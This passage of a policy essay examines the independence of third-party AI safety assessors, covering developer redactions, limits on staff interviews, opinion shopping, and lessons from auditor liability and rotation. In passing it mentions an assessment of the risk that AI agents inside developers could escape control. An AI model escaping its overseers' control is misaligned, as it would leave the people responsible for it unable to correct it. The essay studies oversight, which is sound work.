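Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

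The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

The published report therefore resembles a plain legal opinion on a question that called for a reasoned one. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. But the public version omits much of the reasoning behind the conclusion, so a second assessor could not tell from it whether METR had weighed the evidence well.

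Redaction does not always go this far. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about how fast a company is advancing is unusually valuable to its rivals.

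Although Anthropic had power over the evidence, METR did not simply agree with the company. On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered models that existed on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the best evidence in these cases that an unpaid assessor working on a developer's premises can still disagree with the developer in public.

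### Talking to the staff

Documents tend to contain what a company already knows it should record, so assessors also need to talk to employees. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. OpenAI lets Apollo Research talk freely only with employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

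Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. This prevents one employee's mistake or grudge from becoming a published finding, but it also means that OpenAI may have to attest to a true and damaging remark before anyone outside can read it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

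An employee who knows that the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation may decide not to approach the team. Employees are often the only people who know what an assessor missed, so their silence lowers q, the chance that anyone discovers a weak report, in the yielding condition D × F > q × (L + R).

### How access can do the work of a fee

The same condition explains why an unpaid assessor can still feel pressure. An assessor that charges nothing has no future fees (F) to lose, but donors may support it, and journalists and governments may listen to it, because it has access to the leading developers. Its researchers also need that access for their own work.

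Suppose a nonprofit raises $5 million a year because it can work inside developers, and hopes to do so for three more years. F is then $15 million, even though no developer pays the nonprofit. If a harsh report makes the nonprofit 20 percentage points more likely to lose that access, softening the report is worth $3 million on average. With a 5% chance that someone exposes the softening, L + R would have to exceed $60 million to deter an assessor that cared only about money, which is more than a nonprofit of that size has to lose.

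Most people who work for such nonprofits do care about other things, but the difficulty remains. An assessor who wants AI to be safe may sincerely believe that it is better to accept milder wording and keep access than to publish a blunt report and lose it. This may sometimes be correct, but it also leaves room for the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues described.

Access is also harder to replace than money. An audit firm that loses a client can earn the same fee elsewhere, but only OpenAI can let someone examine OpenAI's unreleased models. The company can apply pressure without expelling an assessor, by answering requests slowly or offering a narrower scope next time.

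Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using "broader and deeper embedded access", but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report without knowing how much access it will have for the second. An investor would worry about an audit firm in the same position, hoping for a larger contract from the client whose accounts it was about to judge. Nothing suggests that Transluce will be lenient with OpenAI, however, and few organisations have been so open about their terms.

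Developers also depend on assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host them, and the companies signed a White House accord that includes a similar pledge. If either company stopped hosting METR after a critical report, that would be news, and few other organisations have METR's experience. This lowers D, the effect of a harsh report on the assessor's chance of being invited back. A well-known assessor that works with several developers has more of this protection than a new one with a single host.

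### Has anyone documented opinion shopping in AI?

The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public performance ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and disclose only the results they liked. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

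The selection problem from the five-assessor example also arises when one judge scores many models. If 27 equally good versions received scores that scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, compared with 11.6 for the best of five. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. Trying several versions and releasing the best is also ordinary engineering, but the ranking misleads readers who don't know how many versions were tried.

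The study shows that developers used private attempts when a ranking's rules allowed them and a good score was valuable. It doesn't show that anyone has shopped for a safety finding this way, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. But a safety assessor that lets a developer submit version after version and reports only the last would create the same opportunity.

Developers have also turned assessors away. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company, and described this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. A refusal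 shows that developers can choose who examines them. It is evidence of opinion shopping only if the developer expected a harsher verdict from the institute than from the assessors it accepted, which neither report establishes.

Opinion shopping in AI could take at least five forms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What the developer chooses | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
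| Assessor | Anthropic and OpenAI picked their embedded assessors; both reportedly kept new models from the UK institute | Whether any developer replaced an assessor to get a better result |
| Scope | OpenAI agreed a narrow subject with each assessor and decides on Transluce's requests for more | Whether it steered anyone away from a known problem |
| Model version | Meta privately tested 27 versions before a release; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Whether anyone has picked versions to pass a safety test |
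| Timing | OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication; METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out in November | Whether any delay was meant to keep a finding from affecting a release |
| Publication | Both companies sought control over reports; Anthropic cut most of METR's key evidence; AVERI's report on Gemini stayed private | Whether a developer has suppressed an unfavourable conclusion |

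The evidence is strongest on publication, where assessors and journalists have documented that developers can edit assessors' reports and have done so. Developers have removed evidence from reports, but there is no record of them changing a verdict. Only the Meta case comes close to full opinion shopping. Successful shopping would leave few traces, however, because an assessor that never got the work has no findings to publish, and one that signed a strict confidentiality agreement can't publish what it found.

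The incentive to shop also depends on how much an unfavourable report harms a developer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations had issued between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

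For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding, so they would have missed any problem a developer fixed quietly. Security teams often have good reasons not to publicize a fix. The study also can't include findings that developers kept confidential, and companies may have responded to those more or less often.

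Still, a published warning does little harm to a developer that doesn't have to answer it publicly. Such a developer has little need to look for a lenient assessor, which may be partly why so few cases of shopping have come to light. Tax opinions became worth shopping for because they removed a penalty. If developers come to need a favorable AI safety report to release a model, win a contract or escape a lawsuit, they will have much more to gain from choosing who writes it.

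## Would liability make assessors refuse a bad sign-off?

The more a favourable report is worth to a developer, the harder the developer will press its assessor to write one. The risk of a lawsuit could push the assessor the other way. In the yielding condition, D × F > q × (L + R), liability raises L, the damages an assessor must pay if someone discovers a bad sign-off. But L stays close to zero if the people harmed can't sue, and American courts have long been reluctant to let them.

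### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

Cardozo (1931) gave the classic reason for this reluctance in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accountants Touche, Niven to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the certificate to lenders, so they supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them who would see them.

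The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger by hand, and the accountants never checked the entry against the company's other books. Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet before lending Stern money. It relied on this one and lost much of the money when Stern went bankrupt.

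A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the accountants' negligence. Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, agreed that the audit had been careless but refused to uphold the award. If accountants owed a duty of care to every lender, he wrote, one slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

In an earlier case, the same court had made public weighers pay a buyer of beans who relied on their mistaken certificate. Cardozo distinguished that case because the weighers had made the certificate for that buyer. He also left accountants liable to lenders for fraud, which includes claiming to know something one doesn't. If an AI assessor wrote that it had verified a developer's training logs but had never opened them, it would risk a fraud claim, even if it believed the logs were fine.

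The rule protects checkers from ruin over a small mistake, but it also means that the more widely a client circulates a certificate, the less likely any one reader is to have a claim for negligence.

American states now use three main tests to decide who besides the client can sue an accountant, according to a ruling on auditors reprinted in the casebook chapter *B. Economic Harm*. The broadest test lets anyone sue if the accountant could reasonably have foreseen their reliance, but only two jurisdictions had adopted it by the time of the ruling. New York requires "near privity", a relationship almost as close as a contract. The middle test comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. FindLaw's *Liability for Attorneys' Opinion Letters* describes the Massachusetts version, which covers people the accountant actually knows will receive the report and rely on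 it.

Under the middle test, a developer's board could probably sue over a careless AI safety report, and so could an insurer that the assessor knew was waiting for it. Someone who read the report online and lost money probably couldn't. A person injured in an accident involving an AI system might have a better claim than an investor who lost money because of the system, since the ruling in *B. Economic Harm* separates a professional's duty over personal injuries from the duty over financial loss.

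### What the law firm knew, and what it said it hadn't checked

An opinion letter passes the narrower tests more easily than an audit report because the law firm addresses it to a named lender or buyer. In *Prudential Ins. Co. of America v. Dewey, Ballantine, Bushby, Palmer & Wood* (1992), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a firm may owe such a recipient a duty. Prudential still lost the case because it could not show that the letter's false assurance had caused its loss.

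Dean Foods did better in Massachusetts in 2004, in a case FindLaw recounts. It had bought West Lynn Creamery after the dairy's law firm wrote that, to its knowledge, the company faced no undisclosed government investigation. The firm's own litigators had been representing West Lynn in a criminal grand jury investigation for about nine months. The lawyers on the deal had recommended that their client disclose it, but one of the litigators guessed the matter had probably gone away, and nobody told the partner who had to approve the letter. West Lynn later pleaded guilty and paid a $7.2 million fine.

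The judge found the firm negligent, partly because it had broken its own rules for reviewing letters. The phrase "to our knowledge" didn't protect the firm, because the judge counted what all its lawyers knew, not just those working on the sale.

The court reached the opposite result in *Fortress Credit Corp. v. Dechert LLP* (2011). Marc Dreier, then a lawyer, asked Fortress and other lenders for a $50 million loan, supposedly for a property company owned by Sheldon Solow. The lenders wanted an independent law firm to confirm that the borrower had properly signed the loan papers, and Dechert gave that opinion. Dreier had forged the signatures, and Solow's company knew nothing about the loan.

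The New York appeal court accepted that the lenders and Dechert were in near privity, because Dechert had addressed the letter to them and knew they would rely on it. But Dechert had written in the letter that it assumed all signatures were genuine and had not investigated the facts, and the lenders' lawyers had read those words before accepting it. The court dismissed the claim, and the New York Appellate Division, First Department (2012) cleared a second law firm on virtually identical facts.

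Dechert did what the conventions for opinion letters allow, and the lenders could have asked it to telephone Solow. But the two cases together suggest that a firm is fairly safe if it openly declines to look for the relevant facts, even though it can be liable for overlooking them when they are in its files. If courts treated AI assessors the same way, the threat of a negligence suit might lead assessors to check less and assume more, which is what a developer shopping for a narrow scope would want.

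The law also varies between courts. In the same year as Dean Foods, another judge of the same Massachusetts court held that a borrower's law firm owed the banks no duty of care, because such a duty could conflict with its duty to its client, but still let the banks sue for misrepresentation. In New Jersey, *Petrillo v. Bachenberg* extended a lawyer's duty to some outsiders whose reliance the lawyer should have foreseen. New York courts are much less forgiving when the lawyer allegedly knew the letter was false, and Meyer Suozzi (2017) described a ruling that let such a case proceed.

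The client may be unable to sue either. When a company's managers commit fraud, courts may treat the fraud as the company's own and bar the company from recovering damages from an auditor who missed it. Business Law Today's *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup* calls this rule and the limits on outsiders' claims "a formidable pair of obstacles". A developer that deceived its assessor might face the same bar, and nobody could then hold the assessor liable for careless work.

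### Enron's lawyers in court

Investors who can't sue an adviser for negligence may try Section 10(b), the main American law against securities fraud. In *Central Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that private investors could not use it against people who merely helped someone else commit fraud. Congress responded in 1995 by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, pursue such helpers, but did not restore investors' right to sue them.

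Enron's shareholders therefore had to show that its law firms had committed fraud themselves. In December 2002, Judge Melinda Harmon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the claims against two of the firms in *In Re Enron Corp. Securities, Derivative & ERISA Lit* (2002). At that stage, she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true.

Harmon kept Vinson & Elkins in the case. The shareholders alleged that the firm wrote true-sale opinions and helped set up the entities that hid Enron's debts, but Harmon indicated that it might have escaped liability if it had stayed silent in public. The shareholders also alleged that it helped write what Enron told investors, which made it "essentially a co-author".

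Harmon dismissed the claims against Kirkland & Ellis, which had represented some of the partnerships that did deals with Enron. The allegations suggested serious conflicts of interest, but the firm had prepared its documents for private transactions. Nobody alleged that it had written its opinion letters for the shareholders or that the letters had reached them.

In *The Recent Opinion in the Enron Shareholders’ Suit*, Sebok (2003) doubted that this distinction made sense, since Enron could not have hidden its debts without the partnerships. In a second column, *The Enron Shareholders’ Suit*, Sebok (2003) suggested that Harmon feared a flood of lawsuits against anyone connected with a dishonest company. That fear is reasonable, but the distinction favours checkers who work out of sight. An AI assessor who reported privately to a developer's board would be safer from liability than one who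 helped draft the public summary, even if both had approved the same dangerous model.

The firms' eventual payments had little to do with who won in 2002. According to Robbins Geller's *UC Reaches $13.5 Million Settlement Kirkland & Ellis in Enron Securities Class Action*, Kirkland & Ellis agreed to pay the shareholders $13.5 million because they could still appeal its dismissal. Vinson & Elkins paid nothing to the shareholders, who dropped it from the case in January 2007, as Harmon recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *In Re Enron Corporation Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*. They said they did so because of the firm's finances, not the merits, and the firm's own lawyer had argued that it could not pay a large judgment.

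The shareholders preferred to pursue banks. By the time of the Kirkland settlement, they had obtained more than $7.3 billion, about $6.6 billion of it from three banks. Andersen Worldwide, the auditor's international organisation, contributed $32 million.

Vinson & Elkins settled with Enron's bankruptcy estate. Fox News' *Enron law firm agrees to 30m settlement* reported that the firm paid $30 million and gave up a claim for $3.9 million in fees, without admitting fault. Together, these amounts are slightly less than the $35 million that Enron paid the firm in 2001 alone, according to the Los Angeles Times. *VE Under the Enron Microscope*, a blog post quoting BusinessWeek, put investors' losses at $40 billion, or about 88 times the firm's total revenue that year.

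These figures support Koniak's argument in *Corporate Fraud* (2003) that lawyers who assist a fraud return at most a token part of their fees. Schwarcz, in *Financial Information Failure and Lawyer Responsibility* (2006), saw the courts moving towards greater liability and warned of a possible flood of lawsuits. He had good grounds at the time, because several courts had found ways around *Central Bank*.

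The U.S. Supreme Court then closed most of those routes. In *Stoneridge Investment Partners, LLC v. Scientific-Atlanta, Inc.* (2008), it required investors to show that they had relied on the defendant's own statements or conduct. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Attempt to Impose "Scheme" Liability on Secondary Actors* explained that this protected law firms, banks and auditors that had helped a client mislead investors but had made no misleading disclosures themselves.

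The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), holding that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, so helping to draft a prospectus is not enough. This holding undercuts Harmon's co-author theory. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) extended liability to people who knowingly pass on someone else's false statement, but a law firm that quietly drafts for a client remains hard to sue.

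An AI assessor that publishes a report under its own name makes the statements in it, so *Janus* would not protect it. But securities law would still be of limited use. It compensates people who bought or sold securities, so someone harmed by a cyberattack that a model made possible has no claim. A section 10(b) claim also requires proof that the assessor acted knowingly or with severe recklessness.

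### When rating agencies refused to be experts

Another part of securities law makes it much easier to hold professionals liable. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement. If the statement includes an expert's report, the expert must consent in writing and can be liable for false statements in that report. Investors don't have to prove fraud, and the expert can avoid liability only by showing that it investigated reasonably. Arthur Andersen had agreed to be such an expert for Enron's prospectuses, according to the shareholders' complaint.

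For decades an SEC rule exempted credit rating agencies from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, repealed the exemption. The large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements.

That immediately stalled public sales of securities backed by car loans and similar debts. SEC rules required issuers to disclose the ratings if a sale depended on them, but issuers couldn't do so without the agencies' consent. On July 22, the day after the Act became law, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit that they would not recommend action against it for leaving the ratings out. They first allowed this for six months, then extended it indefinitely in November.

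The agencies kept selling ratings and investors kept using them, so the new liability never applied in the market where legislators most wanted it. We therefore can't tell whether expert liability would have made ratings more accurate, but the episode does show that a few checkers can defeat a liability rule if they can refuse the legal role and still do the paid work. The regulator had also left itself no way to enforce the rule except by letting the market stay shut.

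### The certifier of the PIP implants

Medical devices are closer to AI in that the people at risk neither hire the certifier nor read its reports. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to approve its quality system, as European law required before it could sell breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, so the women who had received its implants sought compensation from TÜV.

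| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable to women and distributors who sued |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is not liable |
| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | Certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act on signs that a device breaks the rules; national law governs damages |
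| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | One patient's claim for €40,000 fails |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | The 2015 decision was wrong, and another court must rehear the case |
| February 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | A certifier can in principle be liable to patients; a lower court must decide whether TÜV broke its duties |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV was negligent and is liable to many of the women |

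Disputes over payments to individual women continued after the Paris ruling, more than eleven years after the discovery. A delay that long reduces the deterrent. If money grows at 7% a year, a firm that must pay $10 million in eleven years needs to set aside about $4.8 million now. The managers who accepted the client may have left by the time the firm pays.

The courts accepted that a certifier could owe a duty to patients who had never seen its certificate, which goes well beyond *Ultramares*. But TÜV was deceived, and the rulings concern how thoroughly it should have checked. They offer little evidence on whether liability would make a certifier refuse after finding a problem.

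The European ruling also shows that a liability case depends heavily on what the checker was required to do. In 2013, before most of the rulings, the European Commission recommended that certifiers make unannounced visits. A 2017 regulation made these visits compulsory, so a certifier that skips one can no longer argue that it wasn't required.

### Negligence, strict liability or repayment?

Legislators could design liability for AI assessors in several ways. Under negligence, a victim must prove that the assessor was careless. Under strict liability, the assessor pays for a specified kind of failure even if the assessor was careful. A regulator could instead withdraw a licence or make the assessor return its fee.

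After Enron, the American law professors Frank Partnoy and John Coffee disagreed about how to make strict liability affordable for gatekeepers. In 2001, Partnoy proposed that gatekeepers bear a share of whatever their client owed investors for securities fraud. The gatekeeper and client could agree on the share, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 10%. Coffee worried that even a small share of an enormous loss could destroy an audit firm. In *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004), he preferred to cap liability at a multiple of the gatekeeper's annual revenue from the client, such as ten times.

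The difference would be large in AI. If a model caused $10 billion of damage, a 5% share under Partnoy's approach would cost its assessor $500 million. Under Coffee's cap, an assessor that earned $1 million a year from the developer would owe only $10 million. Partnoy's approach is attractive in principle because the penalty grows with the damage, but no small assessor could pay $500 million. An assessor could plan for Coffee's cap, but the penalty would be no larger for a $10 billion disaster than for a $10 million one.

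The yielding condition shows whether such a cap would be enough. Suppose the assessor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes for three more years, so F is $3 million. Refusing to sign would halve its chance of keeping the work (D = 0.5), so yielding is worth $1.5 million. The assessor has $20 million to pay claims, and each of its four other clients also pays $1 million a year for three years. To isolate the effect of each rule, the table leaves out damage to reputation (R = 0).

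| Rule | Loss if someone exposes the bad sign-off | Average loss at q = 5% | Average loss at q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay one year's fee | $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, where victims have a one-in-four chance of proving fault | $20 million if they succeed | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Strict liability capped at ten times the annual fee | $10 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
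| Loss of licence, and so of the other four clients | $12 million | $600,000 | $2.4 million |

At a 5% chance of exposure, none of these rules outweighs the $1.5 million. A higher cap wouldn't either, because losing everything it has would cost the assessor only $1 million on average. At 20%, strict liability and loss of the licence are each enough to deter the assessor. The ten-times cap starts to deter once the chance of exposure passes 15%. Combining the cap with loss of the licence lowers that threshold to about 7%, so the two together could deter a bad sign-off when neither would alone.

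The capped rule also deters more than a negligence rule, even though its maximum payment is half as large, because victims don't have to prove fault. This assumes that victims can prove negligence one time in four. If they could prove it more than half the time, the negligence rule would deter more.

Repaying the fee is a weak deterrent by itself, as the Vinson & Elkins settlement suggests. But it is cheap to administer, and a regulator could order it before anyone is hurt.

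Strict liability also costs honest assessors money. If a careful sign-off still had a 2% chance of leading to a full $10 million payment, the assessor would need another $200,000 to cover the risk, and would probably add this to its price. Unlike a penalty for deliberate dishonesty, strict liability therefore gives assessors a reason to charge more for riskier models and to doubt their own optimism.

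A liability cap based on fees doesn't work for assessors who charge nothing. METR took no payment for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a cap of ten times its fee would be zero, even though it depends on the company for access. A law would have to set a minimum cap or base the cap on what the assessment cost. Too high a minimum could drive out the nonprofits, which have the least money and do some of the most useful work.

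### Can an assessor pay for a catastrophe?

An AI accident could cause losses thousands of times greater than an assessor's assets, and no liability rule can make the assessor pay more than it has.

This is a strong objection to relying on assessors for compensation, but a weaker one to using liability as a deterrent. A penalty deters a bad sign-off if its expected size exceeds what the assessor gains by yielding, which may be a few million dollars. The developer, which built the model and has far more money, can remain responsible for the rest. Compulsory insurance could increase what an assessor can pay, though it would also shift some of the cost away from the people who signed.

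A law that shifted the developer's liability to its assessor would be much worse than one that held both liable. Under the first law, the developer could buy a certificate from a nearly bankrupt assessor and leave victims with nobody to sue who could pay damages.

### People who never read the report

Causation is harder to prove for an AI safety sign-off than for a legal opinion on a loan or purchase. In Dean Foods, the buyer testified that it would not have completed the purchase without the law firm's statement, and the judge believed it. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack has probably never heard of the assessor, so can't claim to have relied on its sign-off. The developer might also have released the model without the sign-off, and the attacker might have succeeded with a different model.

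Part of this difficulty disappears if the law forbids releasing a model without a satisfactory report. A victim could then argue that an honest refusal would have kept the model off the market. The victim would still need to show that the model contributed to the attack, and the developer owns the logs that might prove it.

Legislators can avoid the rest of the problem by penalising assessors for a bad report instead of for the harm it causes. If another examiner repeats some of the tests and finds that the assessor misreported its results, a regulator can take back the fee or suspend the licence straight away. This also covers dangerous sign-offs that caused no damage, which an injury lawsuit would not. But regulators need to know what counts as a competent test, and many AI tests still have no agreed standards.

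### Would the assessors walk away?

The rating agencies' refusal is a serious warning for AI, which has even fewer experienced assessors than the bond market has rating agencies. Some of these assessors are nonprofits that could return to research. If every assessor refused to accept a new liability rule, a government would have to block new model releases or drop the rule, and developers would press it to drop the rule.

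The agencies could easily avoid liability by declining to be experts in the legal sense, and still sell ratings. An AI law could prevent this by attaching liability to any report that a developer uses to meet a legal requirement, whether or not the assessor consents to be called an expert. Assessors could then avoid liability only by giving up that work. They would be less likely to give it up if liability were capped, or if the law introduced it in stages, starting with deliberate misreporting and extending it to careless work once standards exist.

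Some departures would be welcome, since an assessor that leaves because it couldn't pay for its mistakes may have been relying on nobody checking its work. But large consulting firms can absorb a $10 million loss more easily than small specialists, so the rule might also drive out the people who understand the models best.

### Reports written for the lawyers

Assessors who stay in the market may protect themselves by signing reports that commit them to very little. The assumptions in Dechert's opinion letter protected the firm in court, and after the rules for tax opinions became strict, tax advisers put disclaimers at the bottom of most e-mails. An AI assessor could likewise assume that the developer supplied the right model, kept complete logs and disclosed every relevant test.

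Courts don't accept every qualification. In the Massachusetts bank case, the phrase "to our knowledge" and the list of documents the law firm had reviewed helped the banks, because the judge thought they implied superior knowledge. But a lawmaker who wants useful reports would do better to list the facts that an assessor must check for itself. For instance, the law might require the assessor to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, so that it could not escape liability by assuming this.

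Assessors might also refuse too often. Another part of Dodd-Frank made rating agencies easier to sue, and Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act. They found that after the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. This is only a comparison over time, and the agencies may have been reacting to public anger after the crisis as well as to the law.

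If AI assessors reacted the same way, they would wrongly refuse more safe models. The developers of those models would have an honest reason to seek a second assessor, and outsiders would find it harder to tell them from developers shopping for a lenient one. A liability rule that covers only wrongful approvals encourages wrongful refusals. A regulator could reduce them by also reviewing a sample of refusals, so that an assessor that failed every difficult model would have to explain why.

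## Would rotating assessors help?

While liability makes a bad sign-off more costly for an assessor, rotation reduces the incentive to yield by limiting the future fees the assessor can earn by pleasing the developer.

People use "rotation" loosely, and several rules with different effects go under that name or alongside it.

| Rule | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the signing individual | A new person leads the work and signs the report | The firm keeps the client and its fees |
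| Rotation of the firm | Another firm takes over | The client picks the successor |
| Fixed term the client can't cut short | The client can't dismiss the checker over a harsh report | The client still makes the first appointment |
| Cooling-off period for staff | People must wait before moving between checker and client | The firm's own interest in the fees |

A law firm usually writes an opinion letter for a single deal, and no rule stops the client from using the same firm for the next one. The evidence on rotation therefore comes from financial audit, where the same auditor returns every year, much as an AI assessor may return for each new model.

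### The American and European rules

After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the partners who lead and review a listed company's audit to rotate off it after five years but lets their firm stay indefinitely.

In 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, asked for comments on rotating firms too. Its 2011 paper included the argument that Arthur Andersen would have treated Enron very differently in 1996 if it had known that a rival would take over the audit in 1997. According to Posner (2015), the board's chairman, James Doty, argued that regulators had to deal with "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". Within months Doty conceded that firm rotation would bring serious operational challenges, and in 2014 the board said it was not pursuing the idea.

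The European Union went further by requiring banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, under a 2014 regulation that took effect in 2016. De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, explain the exceptions. A member state may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A regulator can add up to two more years in exceptional cases. The old firm must give its successor a hand-over file and cannot audit the company again for four years. The EU also requires lead partners to leave a company's audit after seven years and wait three years before returning.

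### Why did Italian auditors get stricter?

Italy passed a firm-rotation law in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. A strict auditor therefore risked losing the client during the first six years, but in the last three it could not be reappointed anyway.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, used this to test whether the hope of reappointment makes auditors lenient. They searched 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004 for unusually large amounts of working capital, such as stock and unpaid customer bills, because companies can inflate their profits by overstating these items. The unusual amounts were lower in the auditor's last term than in its first, by an average of 1.2% of sales.

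The result fits the theory, but it could also arise because an auditor knows a company better in the eighth year than in the second. Learning should already have helped by the second term, yet a simple comparison of averages found no significant change between the first and second terms, which favours the reappointment explanation. However, cautious accounts aren't necessarily accurate.

A second Italian study, *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015), was much less favourable to rotation. Outgoing auditors didn't reduce their effort in their final year, but they charged 7% more than normal. In their first year, their successors worked 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less, or about 28% less per hour. They later recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years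 after a rotation than in later years.

Both studies found better accounts late in an auditor's tenure, but their explanations differ. In 2006, an Italian law made a good test possible by replacing the renewable terms with a single nine-year term, during which the company can't use a renewal date to replace its auditor. The late improvement should have disappeared if auditors had become stricter only because they had stopped hoping for reappointment, and remained if they had been learning. The data in the first study end in 2004, too early to show which happened.

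The discount is itself a problem, because a new assessor that loses money in its first year has to keep the client long enough to earn it back. Under renewable terms, the assessor is therefore most dependent on the client at the start, which is also when it knows the least about the client.

### Do new auditors make more mistakes?

Italy's stock-market regulator suspends audit partners whom it suspects of breaking auditing standards. Cameran and colleagues report that 58% of these penalties concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. About 39% of the accounts in their sample came from those years, so auditors new to a client seem to have received about one and a half times their share of the penalties.

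Dutch evidence that errors are more likely in first-year audits is weaker than it first appears. Between 2012 and 2016, 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed audit firms, mostly because they expected a national rotation law. De Jong and colleagues did not measure errors in these audits. They based their conclusion on a survey in which 57% of respondents agreed that errors are more likely in the first year and 18% disagreed. When they compared published accounts on seven possible signs of a strict audit, they found none linked to an auditor's first year.

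One sign was linked to the last year before rotation, when the odds of a company issuing a profit warning or writing down an asset were about a third of those in other years. Italian auditors, in contrast, seemed to become stricter as they left. But the whole study included only 48 such events, and a company may issue a profit warning for reasons unrelated to its auditor.

Many other studies compare new auditors with long-serving ones where no rule requires rotation. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, explain why these comparisons can mislead. Companies with aggressive accounts change auditors more often, partly because they are shopping for opinions. New auditors therefore have more of these clients, whose accounts look poor even if the auditor does careful work.

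Changing only the partner seems to cause fewer errors than changing the firm. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make before a company publishes its accounts. They found higher-quality audits in the years immediately around a partner's rotation. A new partner inherits the firm's files and can ask the old team questions, which may be why unfamiliarity with the client did less harm than in Italy. In *Auditor rotation*, a review of the research, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) likewise judge that firm rotation has had limited or negative effects on quality and that partner rotation may be the better compromise.

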